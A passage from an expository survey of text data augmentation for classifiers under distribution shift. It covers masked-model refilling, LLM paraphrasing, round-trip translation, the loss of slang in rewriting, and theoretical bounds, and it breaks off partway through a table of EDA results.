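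The slang remains here because the program happened not to blank it out. Everything outside the blanks stays as the writer typed it, which is an advantage over translation for informal text, but filling in a few blanks cannot change the structure of a sentence much.

### SSMBA

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, blank out far more. They start from the idea that natural sentences occupy a small region, or manifold, within the space of all possible strings of words. Corrupting a sentence moves it off the manifold, and letting a language model repair it moves it back, usually to a different point nearby. The algorithm works as follows:

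1. Train a classifier, the teacher, on the original labelled texts.
2. Select a fixed percentage of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. Blank out 80% of those selected, replace 10% with random tokens, and leave 10% unchanged.
3. Have a masked language model predict the selected tokens, and draw replacements from its predictions.
4. Keep the original label, or use the teacher to assign a new one.
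5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each copy, then train the final classifier on the originals and the copies.

The texts in their dataset of clothing reviews average 35 tokens. At 45% corruption, the program selects about 16 of these and blanks out about 13. It blanks out or replaces any given word in about 40% of copies (0.45 × 0.9), so if a single word such as "awful" determines the rating, the model may fill in "lovely" instead.

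Ng and colleagues compared three ways to label a rewritten copy. The simplest is to keep the original label, even if it no longer fits. The other two use another classifier, called the teacher. A hard label is the teacher's most probable answer for the new text. A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, such as 0.6 for one star, 0.3 for two stars and 0.1 for three, which the final classifier learns to reproduce. Hard and soft labels from an inaccurate teacher made the final classifier worse, but soft labels gave the best results once the teacher's accuracy passed a threshold. The threshold depended on the task, and on one deliberately difficult dataset even a poor teacher helped.

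A teacher model can correct the label when refilling has changed the meaning, but any false association it learned from the original reviews, such as "Jonny" indicating praise, will carry over into the labels it assigns.

To find the best amount of corruption, Ng and colleagues trained convolutional networks with soft labels on reviews of baby clothes and tested them on other clothing categories, which were OOD. They trained 100 models for each corruption percentage. The OOD gain varied little below 50% corruption, peaked at 45%, and then declined. Even at 95%, the augmented models did better than the unaugmented one. A copy with 95% of its tokens corrupted retains little of the original, so the gain there probably came from the teacher's labels on effectively new texts.

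The 45% figure comes from one product category and one kind of network, and may not apply elsewhere. On natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, training with heavy corruption gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. (The paper calls this task more robust to noise than sentiment analysis in one place and more sensitive in another.) The gains are also small. In the baby clothes experiments, the standard refilling model and one nearly three times as large each added 0.78 points of OOD accuracy, while a smaller one added 0.73. Drawing from all possible replacements worked better than drawing only from the most probable ones, and more copies gave larger and steadier gains.

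### Asking a large language model

A large language model needs only the text and an instruction to write a paraphrase. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, asked ChatGPT to rephrase each sentence five times, and told it in a separate message that it was a crowd worker who made a living from paraphrasing. Given the parking complaint, a model might return "Someone has parked their van across my driveway again. Please could you look into this?" The paraphrase is faithful and the label is still right, but the insult, the capitals and "pls" are gone.

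Cegin and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the same sentences that paid crowd workers had paraphrased in an earlier study about banking questions. One of the researchers checked every ChatGPT paraphrase and judged all of them valid. ChatGPT's paraphrases contained 1,218 different words, against 946 in the workers' paraphrases. When the prompt also banned overused words, ChatGPT's figure rose to 1,656, against 1,487 for workers with the same restriction. But ChatGPT never replaced a name with a variant, such as "NY" with "New York", which the workers did well. Using ChatGPT cost about one six-hundredth as much as paying the workers.

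They then trained classifiers on one set of paraphrases or the other and tested them on the remaining texts from the five datasets that supplied the original sentences. They call this test OOD because people had not written those texts as paraphrases, though the subjects and labels were the same. BERT did clearly better with ChatGPT's paraphrases than with the human ones on three datasets (87.6% against 79.5% in the best case) and about equally well on the other two. They trained no classifier without paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether either set improved robustness.

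The model can also write new examples for a label instead of paraphrasing existing ones. Asked for complaints about illegal parking, it might produce "There's been a skip lorry on the double yellows outside the school all week." The school and the double yellow lines are details that no paraphrase of the original complaint would add. But whether a new example fits its label depends entirely on the model's interpretation of the label. It might also produce "The ticket machine on Mill Road ate my coins," which is about parking but not illegal parking.

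*Transplant Then Regenerate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A language model writes plausible text before and after the original, then replaces the original with new text that fits the gap. On film reviews, 88% of the three-word sequences in the originals and new texts together were distinct, compared with 69% for round-trip translation and 54% for ordinary paraphrases by a language model. When real reviews were added instead, the figure was 99%.

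### The pull towards standard English

In the invented examples, both translation and the large language model turned a casual complaint into a polite one. If this happens regularly, it matters to anyone who wants a classifier to handle slang and dialect. Suppose 30 of 100 training complaints are informal, and a program adds five standard-English paraphrases of each one. The informal share drops from 30% to 5%.

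Several papers report that rewriting can make text more standard or formal. *Data Augmentation for Mental Health Classification on Social Media* (2021) notes that translating posts into German and back turned ill-formed writing into standard English and removed spelling mistakes. *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, cites work that used round-trip translation deliberately to make text more formal. Cegin and colleagues read ChatGPT's paraphrases and noticed that they avoided slang and incorrect grammar. About 5% of the paraphrases were odd in style, usually because they were very formal. One request for the location of a bank became "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" That example comes from the prompts that banned common words, which must have encouraged such roundabout wording, and the crowd worker role may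 also have affected the style.

None of these studies counted slang or dialect words before and after rewriting, so the size of the loss is unclear, and the available measurements are indirect. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess a scientist's native language, or variety of English, from a paper's abstract. One classifier's accuracy fell from 72.8% on papers published up to 2015 to 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. When language models rewrote abstracts, performance fell by more than it had over those years. Another classifier's score for recognising British English dropped from 0.565 to 0.235 over the same period, mostly because it mistook British papers for American ones.

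Most of the decline came before 2023, when researchers had good machine translation but not ChatGPT. This timing is consistent with translation also making writing more uniform, although scientific English may have changed for other reasons. The study shows that rewriting can remove traces of a writer's background even from careful, formal prose such as abstracts, but it gives no figure for text full of slang.

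Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, found that a language model's paraphrases tended towards a medium length. They were longer than the originals in datasets of short texts and shorter in datasets of long ones. New texts that the model wrote from a label alone were about two to four times as long as real ones.

Refilling probably does less harm to slang. At 45% corruption, a given word has roughly a 60% chance of staying as it was, and the model may restore some of the others. Prompts can also ask for variety, as when Radliński and colleagues asked GPT models to write new comments that differed in slang, tone and length. Their study did not test whether the models' slang resembles what people in Leeds or Durban actually write.

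Standardised paraphrases might help a city that trains its classifier on text messages and then uses it on letters. They are risky when the classifier is trained on formal text and used on informal text, such as when it goes from letters to text messages or from British newspapers to South African street slang.

### Paraphrases against plain copies

Recent comparisons mostly use in-distribution test data, so they show which methods improve a classifier on familiar kinds of text. Several include a control like Marivate and Sefara's, which repeats the original texts unchanged.

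Radliński and colleagues tested on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. They added texts only for the five rarest emotions, which had between 75 and 291 examples each, and trained two pretrained models, LaBSE and DistilBERT. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for those five emotions, on in-distribution data.

| Texts added for the rare emotions | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
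|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Plain copies (fivefold) | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases, requested one at a time | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| New texts by GPT-3.5, with five examples in the prompt | 0.326 | 0.309 |
| Round trips with GPT-4 | 0.341 | 0.313 |
| Round trips with DeepL | 0.377 | 0.387 |

Plain copying accounts for most of the improvement, 70% of DeepL's gain with LaBSE and 62% with DistilBERT. GPT-4's paraphrases did no better than copies. DeepL's round-trip translations were the best overall, although they changed the wording least. Part of their lead may come from quantity, since ten pivot languages can supply ten versions of a text. Results also varied considerably between set-ups. One prompt for GPT-3.5 paraphrases gave the highest LaBSE score, 0.388, but only 0.266 with DistilBERT, which was lower than the score for copying.

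In August 2026, Inoshita published a larger benchmark of 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets, with five runs of each combination. Every run trained DistilBERT on 5,000 real texts and about as many added ones, then tested it on the dataset's own test split, so the results are again ID. The reference method, EmbSMOTE, computes a point between the vectors of two texts with the same label, then returns the real training text nearest to that point. It therefore repeats selected training texts and adds no new ones.

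The choice of method made almost no difference on balanced datasets, but it mattered more on datasets where some labels were much rarer than others. The table shows macro-F1 for two versions of GoEmotions, one with 13 labels and one with 28. In the 28-label version, the most common label had over 500 times as many examples as the rarest.

| Texts added | 13 labels | 28 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.460 | 0.182 |
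| Repeated real texts (EmbSMOTE) | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Originals with random punctuation marks inserted | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Round trips through German | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| Paraphrases by Llama 3.1 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
| New texts by Llama 3.1 from the label alone | 0.522 | 0.232 |

Some of the gap between the first two rows may come from longer training rather than from the added texts themselves. Each classifier went through its training data three times in batches of 32, so its weights were updated about 470 times without added texts and about 940 times with them. EmbSMOTE comes closest to a control for this, and neither round trips nor language model paraphrases beat it on these two datasets. Across all seven datasets, the paraphrases did significantly better than EmbSMOTE once and significantly worse four times.

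Inoshita's explanation is that repeated texts always have the right label, whereas generated ones may drift into another class. This is plausible for emotions, where toning down a comment can turn anger into annoyance. Removing slang would also make the paraphrases less like the Reddit comments in the test set. Replacing Llama with a newer language model, Qwen3, in the most elaborate generation method narrowed the gap. With 28 labels, that method's score rose from 0.229 to 0.281, close to EmbSMOTE's 0.292. Both models have only 8 billion parameters, and Inoshita acknowledges that larger ones might change the conclusion. The elaborate method took about an hour of GPU time per run, while training the classifier took 13 seconds. With 1,000 or fewer training texts, the elaborate method scored slightly above EmbSMOTE, but by less than the variation between runs. Plain paraphrases did worse than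 EmbSMOTE at every training set size.

Rewritten texts can be compared with new labelled texts as well as with plain copies. Wang and colleagues started from a small sample of questions sorted into six types and added three texts for each original. ID accuracy rose from 50.8% to 56.5% with round-trip translation, 58.9% with language model paraphrases and 60.9% with their own method. Adding real labelled questions instead raised it to 74.3%.

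### When the extra cost is worth paying

Cegin and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of old and new methods, training 267,300 classifiers on six datasets and testing them on in-distribution data. They varied the number of original texts from 5 to 100 per label. The best older method was usually contextual insertion with BERT, and the best use of a large language model was paraphrasing. When they fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, their most accurate classifier, the two methods did not differ significantly in about 80% of the comparisons. Paraphrasing was significantly better in 13% and insertion in 7%.

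Paraphrasing was mainly useful with 5 to 20 texts per label. Where it helped, it raised accuracy by 2–11% relative to insertion under full fine-tuning. From 30 texts upward, the advantage shrank to 0.5–4%, and insertion did better more often. The table gives the paper's estimates for making 15 copies of each of 100 texts per label, and the share of valid copies in a hand-checked sample.

| Method | Valid copies | Time | CO₂ | Cost |
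|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual insertion | 95–97% | 40 min | 0.047 kg | $0.30 |
| Round-trip translation | 98–99% | 47 min | 0.09 kg | $3 |
| Language model paraphrase | 100% | 70 min | 0.13 kg | $5 |

Five dollars is little compared with a text labeler's wages, so price alone would rarely rule out paraphrasing a single small dataset. The stronger reason to use insertion is that paraphrasing seldom gives a better classifier when there are more than a few dozen texts per label.

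The ranking of methods may also change with the test data. *Use Random Selection for Now* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts for paraphrasing and for writing new texts, using both ID and OOD test sets. RoBERTa was trained on 20 original texts per label plus the texts generated from them. Some prompts included training examples, chosen at random or by one of eight selection rules, and others included none. On ID data, prompts with random examples gave the best classifier in 20 of 63 cases, and prompts without examples never did. On OOD data, prompts with random examples were best in 6 cases and prompts without examples in 10. The best selection rule for OOD data won 14 cases, but the improvements were small and inconsistent. The study did not include a classifier trained on the originals alone, so it ranks the prompts but does not measure how much any of them added.

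Cegin and colleagues suggest that examples in the prompt make the output more like the training texts, which helps on in-distribution data and may hurt elsewhere. Results on individual datasets suggest that register may matter too. Prompts without examples won six of nine cases when sentiment classifiers were trained on tweets and tested on Yelp reviews, but none when they were trained on Yelp reviews and tested on tweets. Without examples, a model probably writes more like a reviewer than like someone on Twitter, which would explain both results, although a single pair of datasets is thin support for a general rule.

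## When training on altered text should help under shift

Most of the experiments so far measured accuracy on text like the training data, and many found only small gains. In theory, altered copies should help on unfamiliar text only if they vary whatever will differ between the training text and the text the classifier is used on, and if their labels stay correct.

### A neighbourhood around each training text

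The usual formal account of augmentation comes from Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*. A builder wants a classifier f with a low average loss over all the texts and labels that a source P could produce. The loss ℓ might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Because P is unknown, ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples instead:

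R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This treats the training texts as the only texts that can occur. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each text xᵢ with a neighbourhood, a distribution Pᵢ over similar texts:

R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

The integral is the average loss over the neighbourhood of text i, which we can estimate by making a few altered copies of the text. For example, "A van is blocking my drive" has six words. If each word has ten possible substitutes, the neighbourhood contains 60 texts that differ from the original by one word, and a program that makes five copies samples five of them. The formula assumes that every text in the neighbourhood has the same label, yᵢ. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, add that a person usually has to decide what counts as a neighbour, which takes expert knowledge of the data.

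The formula supports augmentation under shift only if the target texts fall inside these neighbourhoods and have the same labels there. Taken literally, this condition is very strict, since "I can't get out because of a bakkie" is many edits away from any British complaint. But a classifier can apply what it learns outside the neighbourhoods. Once logistic regression has learned a weight for "bakkie" from altered copies, it applies that weight wherever the word appears. The neighbourhoods therefore need to cover the relevant variation in features, but they don't need to contain the exact target sentences.

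According to Chapelle and colleagues, the result depends on how well the neighbourhoods approximate P, the source of the training set, and on how flexible the classifier is. If the classifier is to be used on text from a new source, Q, the neighbourhoods would have to approximate Q instead. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) presents the method as a remedy for distribution mismatch as well as for scarce data, but a builder who knows nothing about Q has no particular reason to expect the neighbourhoods to spread towards it. Altered copies can also shift the training data away from P. *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk and Its Further Understanding* (2025) treats them as samples from a shifted population, and warns that the gap between the risks on the shifted and original populations can harm generalisation.

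A simple case shows why the direction of the alterations matters. Take a linear model w · x + b with squared loss, and let the copies add independent random noise with variance σⱼ² to each feature j. The average loss over the neighbourhoods is then

(1/n) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + Σⱼ σⱼ² wⱼ²

Chapelle and colleagues point out that with equal variances this is ridge regression, which keeps all the weights small. With unequal variances, the penalty is heaviest on the features that the copies vary most. Varying a feature therefore teaches the model to rely on it less, which helps if the feature is spurious but is a loss if it is useful.

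### How far a copy can move

Altering a text more heavily gives the copy a better chance of resembling the target texts, but also makes its original label more likely to be wrong. A lightly altered copy will probably keep the right label but may add little.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Text Augmentation in a Multi-Task View*, measured part of this trade-off on three English classification tasks, using in-distribution tests. When they trained only on altered copies, synonym replacement worked best with 5% of the words changed, and it raised accuracy by 1.3% on average. When the originals carried half the weight in training, the best rate was 30% and the gain was 2.1%. Heavy alteration without the originals lowered accuracy. Keeping the originals therefore makes larger neighbourhoods usable, but it does not shift them towards any particular target.

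### Four kinds of feature

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, offer a way to choose the direction. They divide the features of an input according to whether each depends on the label and whether it depends on the domain. One of their tasks is to name the species in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, where each camera is a domain:

| Feature | Depends on the label | Depends on the domain | In the photographs |
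|---|---|---|---|
| x_obj | Yes | No | The animal |
| x_noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| x_d:robust | Yes | Yes | The habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| x_d:spu | No | Yes | Two trees in the background or three |

Habitat differs between cameras but is useful everywhere, because a wild elephant is very unlikely to turn up in Guatemala. Habitat matters most when the animal is blurred or half hidden. The number of trees is a spurious feature because it may correlate with the species by chance in the training set but has no connection with it across all possible cameras.

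Augmentation methods differ in which of these features they vary:

- Generic augmentation varies x_noise, for example by mirroring the photograph.
- Domain-invariant augmentation varies x_d:robust and x_d:spu together, for example by pasting the animal onto a background from any camera.
- Targeted augmentation varies x_d:spu and leaves x_d:robust alone, for example by using only backgrounds from cameras that have also photographed that species.

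### Why more examples from the same places do not help

A spurious feature can look predictive when the training set covers few domains, however many examples each domain supplies. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise urgent complaints from nine cities, some with a high share of urgent complaints and some with a low one. The cities also differ in 500 irrelevant yes-or-no traits, such as whether the complaint form asks for a postcode, and each trait is a coin toss in each city. The chance that a given trait matches the pattern of high and low shares in all nine cities, or is its exact opposite, is 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/256, so about two of the 500 traits will do so. Another million complaints from the same cities would not remove these coincidences, but each additional city has an even chance of breaking any one of them.

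Gao and colleagues analyse the same effect in a linear model. Each domain has hidden attributes μ_robust and μ_spu, which vary independently between domains with variance τ². An input's domain-dependent features equal these attributes plus noise of variance σ². The outcome is a number:

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise

The spurious attributes do not affect the outcome. But the model receives only noisy versions of the robust attributes, so it also uses other features that help infer them. With few training domains, x_d:spu helps, because each domain pairs one set of robust attributes with one set of spurious ones. The model in effect memorises these pairs, which are different in new domains.

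The theorems concern excess OOD error, the squared error on new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. They assume D training domains with unlimited examples from each. There are p_dom domain-dependent features, of which p_robust are robust. With γ² = τ²/σ², the results all contain the quantity

B = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

which is the excess error of a model that ignores every domain-dependent feature.

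| Training | Expected excess OOD error |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | At least B(1 − D/p_dom), when D < p_dom |
| Generic | Identical to no augmentation |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly B, whatever the value of D |
| Targeted | At most B[1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D p_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] |

The bound for targeted augmentation requires γ² > 1 and a number of domains D > 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D p_robust) / (1 − r)² for some r between 0 and 1.

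In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. With these values and 250 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.50B without augmentation or with generic augmentation, and at most about 0.03B with targeted augmentation. 250 domains are too few to learn 505 weights but plenty to learn 5, and targeted augmentation removes the need to learn the other 500. Generic augmentation changes nothing because a model trained on unlimited examples already gives x_noise no weight. Domain-invariant augmentation removes the habitat along with the trees, so adding more domains never helps it.

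Few people who build text classifiers have data from 250 domains. With the same values, the theorem that guarantees an advantage for targeted augmentation applies only from about 240 to 311 domains, although the simulations found a clear advantage outside that range too. The model also assumes that the training domains are a random sample from the same population as the new ones. A classifier trained in one British city and used in South Africa doesn't meet this assumption.

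The assumption of unlimited examples also matters, because people usually turn to augmentation when labels are scarce. In simulations with 100,000 examples in total, generic augmentation did not help. With 5,000, it lowered both ID and OOD error because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples by their noise features. Its OOD error was still well above that of targeted augmentation until there were about 1,000 domains. Generic augmentation of a small dataset can therefore resemble method A in the table of invented results, which raised both ID and OOD accuracy.

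### Results on images and sound

Gao and colleagues' experiments used images and audio, not text. Their largest gain came on Camelyon17, where a model predicts whether a patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour. Each hospital is a domain, and three supplied the training slides. Differences in staining give each hospital's slides a characteristic colour, so the targeted method randomly changes the stain colour without altering the cells' shapes.

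| Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% | 24.1 points |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 69.4% | 17.5 points |
| RandAugment, a set of random image edits | 94.9% | 75.3% | 19.6 points |
| Random changes of stain colour | 96.7% | 90.5% | 6.2 points |

RandAugment, the best generic method here, added 10 points of OOD accuracy without requiring anyone to identify a spurious feature. Generic augmentation can also help in the low-sample simulations, though less than targeted augmentation does.

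Preserving the habitat helped too. On the wildlife photographs, pasting animals onto any background raised the OOD F1 from 30.2 to 34.7, and using only backgrounds from suitable cameras raised it to 36.5. For recognising birds by their calls, the corresponding scores were 27.8, 33.7 and 37.8.

The gains were much smaller when the model started from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. Augmentation raised OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and F1 on the wildlife photographs from 43.5 to 45.5. Most modern text classifiers also start from pretrained models, so their gains will probably be closer to these than to the 25 points in the table.

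### Finding the same features in text

Suppose a text classifier marks complaints as urgent or routine, and each city is a domain. A mention of danger, such as an exposed wire, would belong to x_obj. The choice between "van" and "lorry" would be x_noise. Storm damage might be x_d:robust, since some cities have more storms but the damage tends to be urgent anywhere. Register would be x_d:spu if it depends on whether a city accepts complaints by letter or through a messaging line, but has no general connection with urgency.

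On this mapping, a synonym swap usually acts as generic augmentation because it doesn't change the register. "A lorry is blocking my drive" is in the same register as "A van is blocking my drive", and "plz sort the van out" stays casual if "van" becomes "truck". This is an inference from how the method works, and there are exceptions. WordNet may replace "dead" with the more formal "deceased", and vectors computed from tweets may replace a standard word with slang. A builder could test the mapping by training a second classifier to recognise register and running it on originals and copies. If it gives almost every copy the same label as its original, the swaps preserve register.

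Whether a substitution varies noise or a domain-dependent feature also depends on the shift. Replacing "van" with "bakkie" varies noise if the new city differs only in register, but if the new city is in South Africa, it varies a domain-dependent feature and is close to a targeted augmentation.

Text features are harder to separate than stain colour and cell shape. Capitals and exclamation marks are informal, but they may also be evidence that the writer is in trouble. If they are, a program that removes them to vary the register also removes part of x_obj. The builder then has to decide how much of the feature is spurious, and can't do so from the training set alone.

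### A worked example with two registers

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 urgent and 1,000 routine complaints. In training, 90% of the urgent complaints and 10% of the routine ones are informal, but in use, half of each kind are informal. In both settings, 80% of urgent complaints and 20% of routine ones mention danger, whether they are written formally or informally.

A classifier that labels every informal complaint as urgent scores 90% on data like the training set but 50% in use, the same as guessing. Adding the mention of danger as a second feature changes neither score. In naive Bayes, the odds ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for register and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for danger, so the prediction follows register whenever the two disagree.

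If a program adds five synonym-swapped copies of each complaint, the training set grows to 12,000 texts, but 90% of the urgent ones are still informal and the odds ratio for register is still 9. The swaps may well improve the danger feature by teaching the classifier that "blaze" signals danger as "fire" does. If this raised that feature's accuracy from 80% to 84%, its odds ratio would be 5.25, and the classifier would still follow register whenever the two features disagreed.

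Suppose instead that the program rewrites every complaint so that it appears once in each register. Half of the urgent texts and half of the routine ones are then informal, so the odds ratio for register is 1 and the classifier has to rely on danger. It scores 80% in both settings.

A rewriter that produces only formal text gives a result in between. Adding one formal copy of every complaint leaves the informal texts at 900 urgent and 100 routine, so the classifier still labels every informal complaint as urgent. But the formal texts now include many urgent ones, and the classifier uses danger to label formal complaints.

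| Training set | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90% | 50% |
| Originals and synonym swaps | 90% | 50% |
| Originals and formal copies | 85% | 65% |
| Every text in both registers | 80% | 80% |

This matters for round-trip translation and language model paraphrases, which may rewrite casual text in more standard English. These methods can weaken a false link between formality and routine complaints while leaving the link between slang and urgency in place. The last two rows also show that targeted rewriting can lower ID accuracy, because register was a useful clue in the ID data. A builder who chooses between methods by ID accuracy would therefore reject the one that works best after deployment.

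### A bound on the error after rewriting

The complaint example assumes perfect rewriting. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when the rewriting has flaws. Its main application is medical notes, where the label Y is a patient's condition and the attribute C is the caregiver who wrote the note. In the complaint example, C is the register.

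The text X depends on C and on X*, the part of the content that is relevant to the label. The share of each C under each label may change in any way between training and use. Everything else stays fixed, including how the content depends on the label. Feder and colleagues also assume that the text always reveals X*. They call the setting in which every C is equally common under every label P⊥. They prove that the best classifier for P⊥ relies only on X*, has the same error rate in every setting that the assumptions allow, and has the lowest possible worst-case error. The classifier that scores 80% in both settings above is an example.

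With N original texts and K possible values of C, the program makes a version of each text for every value. Lemma 2 of the paper then bounds the error rate R⊥(h) of a classifier h under P⊥. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R⊥(h) ≤ R̂_aug(h) + √(log(1/δ)/N) + (1/K) Σ_c d₁(rewritten texts for c, real texts for c) + λ_aug

R̂_aug(h) is the error rate on the augmented training set, which the builder can measure directly.

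The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample. N counts only the originals, so rewriting 2,000 complaints in two registers still gives N = 2,000. At δ = 0.05, this term is then 3.9 percentage points. Feder and colleagues stress that rewritten texts supply knowledge about how C affects a text and are not extra data in the usual sense. The term is somewhat too small, since it applies to a classifier chosen without looking at the data, and the analysis ignores that the rewriter may have learned from the same texts.

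d₁ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. If 30% of real informal complaints contain slang that the rewriter never produces, the distance for the informal register is at least 0.3. Even if the formal texts are perfect, averaging over the two registers adds at least 15 points to the bound, and more training texts do not reduce this term.

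Finally, λ_aug covers label errors, which d₁ can miss. A rewriter that turned urgent complaints into routine ones and equally many routine ones into urgent ones could produce a perfectly realistic mix of texts with the wrong labels. The paper's main text defines λ_aug as how much higher the error under P⊥ is for the best classifier on the augmented data than for the best classifier under P⊥. This is zero if the rewriting is perfect. The proof in the appendix instead uses the best P⊥ classifier's error on augmented data plus its error under P⊥. In the complaint example, this would be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 even with perfect rewriting, which makes the bound nearly useless. But an earlier step of the proof shows that with perfect rewriting, the expected errors on augmented data and under P⊥ are equal, so the last two terms are unnecessary. An error rate of 20% on the augmented complaints then implies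 at most about 24% under P⊥.

Reweighting is an alternative that leaves the texts as they are. It gives each example the weight P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), estimated from the training set, so that rare combinations count for more. In the complaint example, each of the 100 formal urgent complaints gets a weight of 5, and each of the 900 informal ones gets 0.56. Register and urgency are then unrelated, as they are after perfect rewriting, but the result relies heavily on those 100 texts. The corresponding bound is

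R⊥(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/N

where R̂_w(h) is the weighted training error, d₂ is the average squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. (The definition of d₂ printed in the paper has the ratio of probabilities upside down.) The table gives the allowance for an unlucky sample, with N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05:

| Urgent complaints that are informal in training | Perfect rewriting | Reweighting |
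|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 99% | 3.9 points | 35.0 points |

The second row assumes that 1% of routine complaints are informal. Only 10 formal urgent complaints remain, each with a weight of 50. If there were none, reweighting could not create any, but a rewriter still could. These figures are upper limits and do not predict the actual errors. With enough data, reweighting can overtake augmentation, because the allowance for reweighting keeps shrinking while the flaws in the rewriting remain. Feder and colleagues found that this eventually happened in a simulation with artificial number vectors when the augmentation was heavily flawed.

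Good rewriting is difficult because a program can learn content along with style. In the complaint example, the informal complaints in the training set are mostly urgent, so a program that learns informal style from them may add mentions of danger to routine complaints. Feder and colleagues describe the same problem with a caregiver who often treats high blood pressure and always records it. A naive imitation of that caregiver's style may invent blood pressure readings for other patients. To address this, Feder and colleagues give the rewriter more information about each case, such as medications and test results.

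### When the correct label changes

Both theories assume that the relationship between relevant content and label stays fixed. In Gao and colleagues' model, β_robust is the same in every domain, and in Feder and colleagues' setting, P(y|x*) never changes. However, P(y|x), the probability of a label given the whole text, can still change. For example, 97% of informal complaints that mention danger are urgent in training, compared with 80% in use. Rewriting the text corrects this because, when urgent and routine complaints are equally common, 80% of all complaints that mention danger are urgent in both settings.

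Augmentation cannot correct for a change in P(y|x) that occurs because the same content now has a different correct label. Suppose a city labels complaints about vehicles on the pavement as routine in its training set, but a later access rule makes them urgent. If they account for 20% of complaints, a classifier that follows the old rule perfectly will now be 80% accurate. A program can rewrite "There's a van on the pavement outside number 12" as a letter, a text message or a sentence in South African English, but every version will keep the label "routine". As with "robot", correcting the error requires outside information, such as a few complaints labelled under the new rule.

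## What augmentation adds when labels are few

In theory, generic augmentation helps most when training examples are scarce, because it keeps a model from memorising them. Experiments on text support this for older neural networks. Pretrained models, which most people now start from, gain much less. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are from in-distribution tests.

### Older networks

Wei and Zou tested EDA, their set of simple word edits, on five English classification tasks with a recurrent and a convolutional network. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks and both networks.

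| Training texts | Without EDA | With EDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 0.8 points |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% | 0.9 points |
| All available | 87.8% | 88.6% | 0.8 points |

A related experiment varied the fraction of each dataset used for training. With half of the training texts, EDA reached an average accuracy of 88.6%, slightly above the 88.3% reached with all of them and no augmentation. The second half of a large training set adds little accuracy, so this result doesn't show that EDA doubles the value of every label.

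The results for smaller training sets are more useful to someone building a classifier. With 500 training texts, EDA adds 3.0 points of accuracy, while 1,500 more real texts add 7.7. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data between those two sizes, EDA helps as much as about 360 extra labelled texts. At 2,000 texts, EDA adds only 0.8 points, but the same calculation gives about 750 labelled texts because each new one adds less by then.

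Wei and Zou don't report a comparison with training on plain copies of the original examples, so some of the gain may come from longer training. They also warn that EDA might not help pretrained models much, citing an earlier experiment in which it made a negligible difference to one such model.

### Three pretrained models

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested that warning on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, three pretrained models of similar size. Their six datasets cover sentiment (two), subjectivity, question types, sentence similarity and natural language inference. They trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 examples, and on the full training sets, which they capped at under 10,000.

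The experiments compared ordinary training with two kinds of augmentation. One was EDA, with a check that each synonym had the right part of speech. The other was round-trip translation through German, which produced six candidates for each sentence. Using the candidate that differed most from the original gave the best results. The number of added texts ranged from half to twice the number of originals.

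Each method had the same tuning budget. For every model, dataset and training size, Longpre and colleagues did the following:

1. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.
2. Train three times with each combination and choose the one with the best average validation accuracy.
3. Train 20 times with the chosen settings.
4. Keep the ten runs with the best validation accuracy and average their test accuracy.

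The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from either kind of augmentation. The first two rows give Wei and Zou's results for EDA alone on five datasets, three of which the newer study also uses. Their LSTM is a recurrent network, and their CNN is a convolutional one.

| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
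| CNN | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
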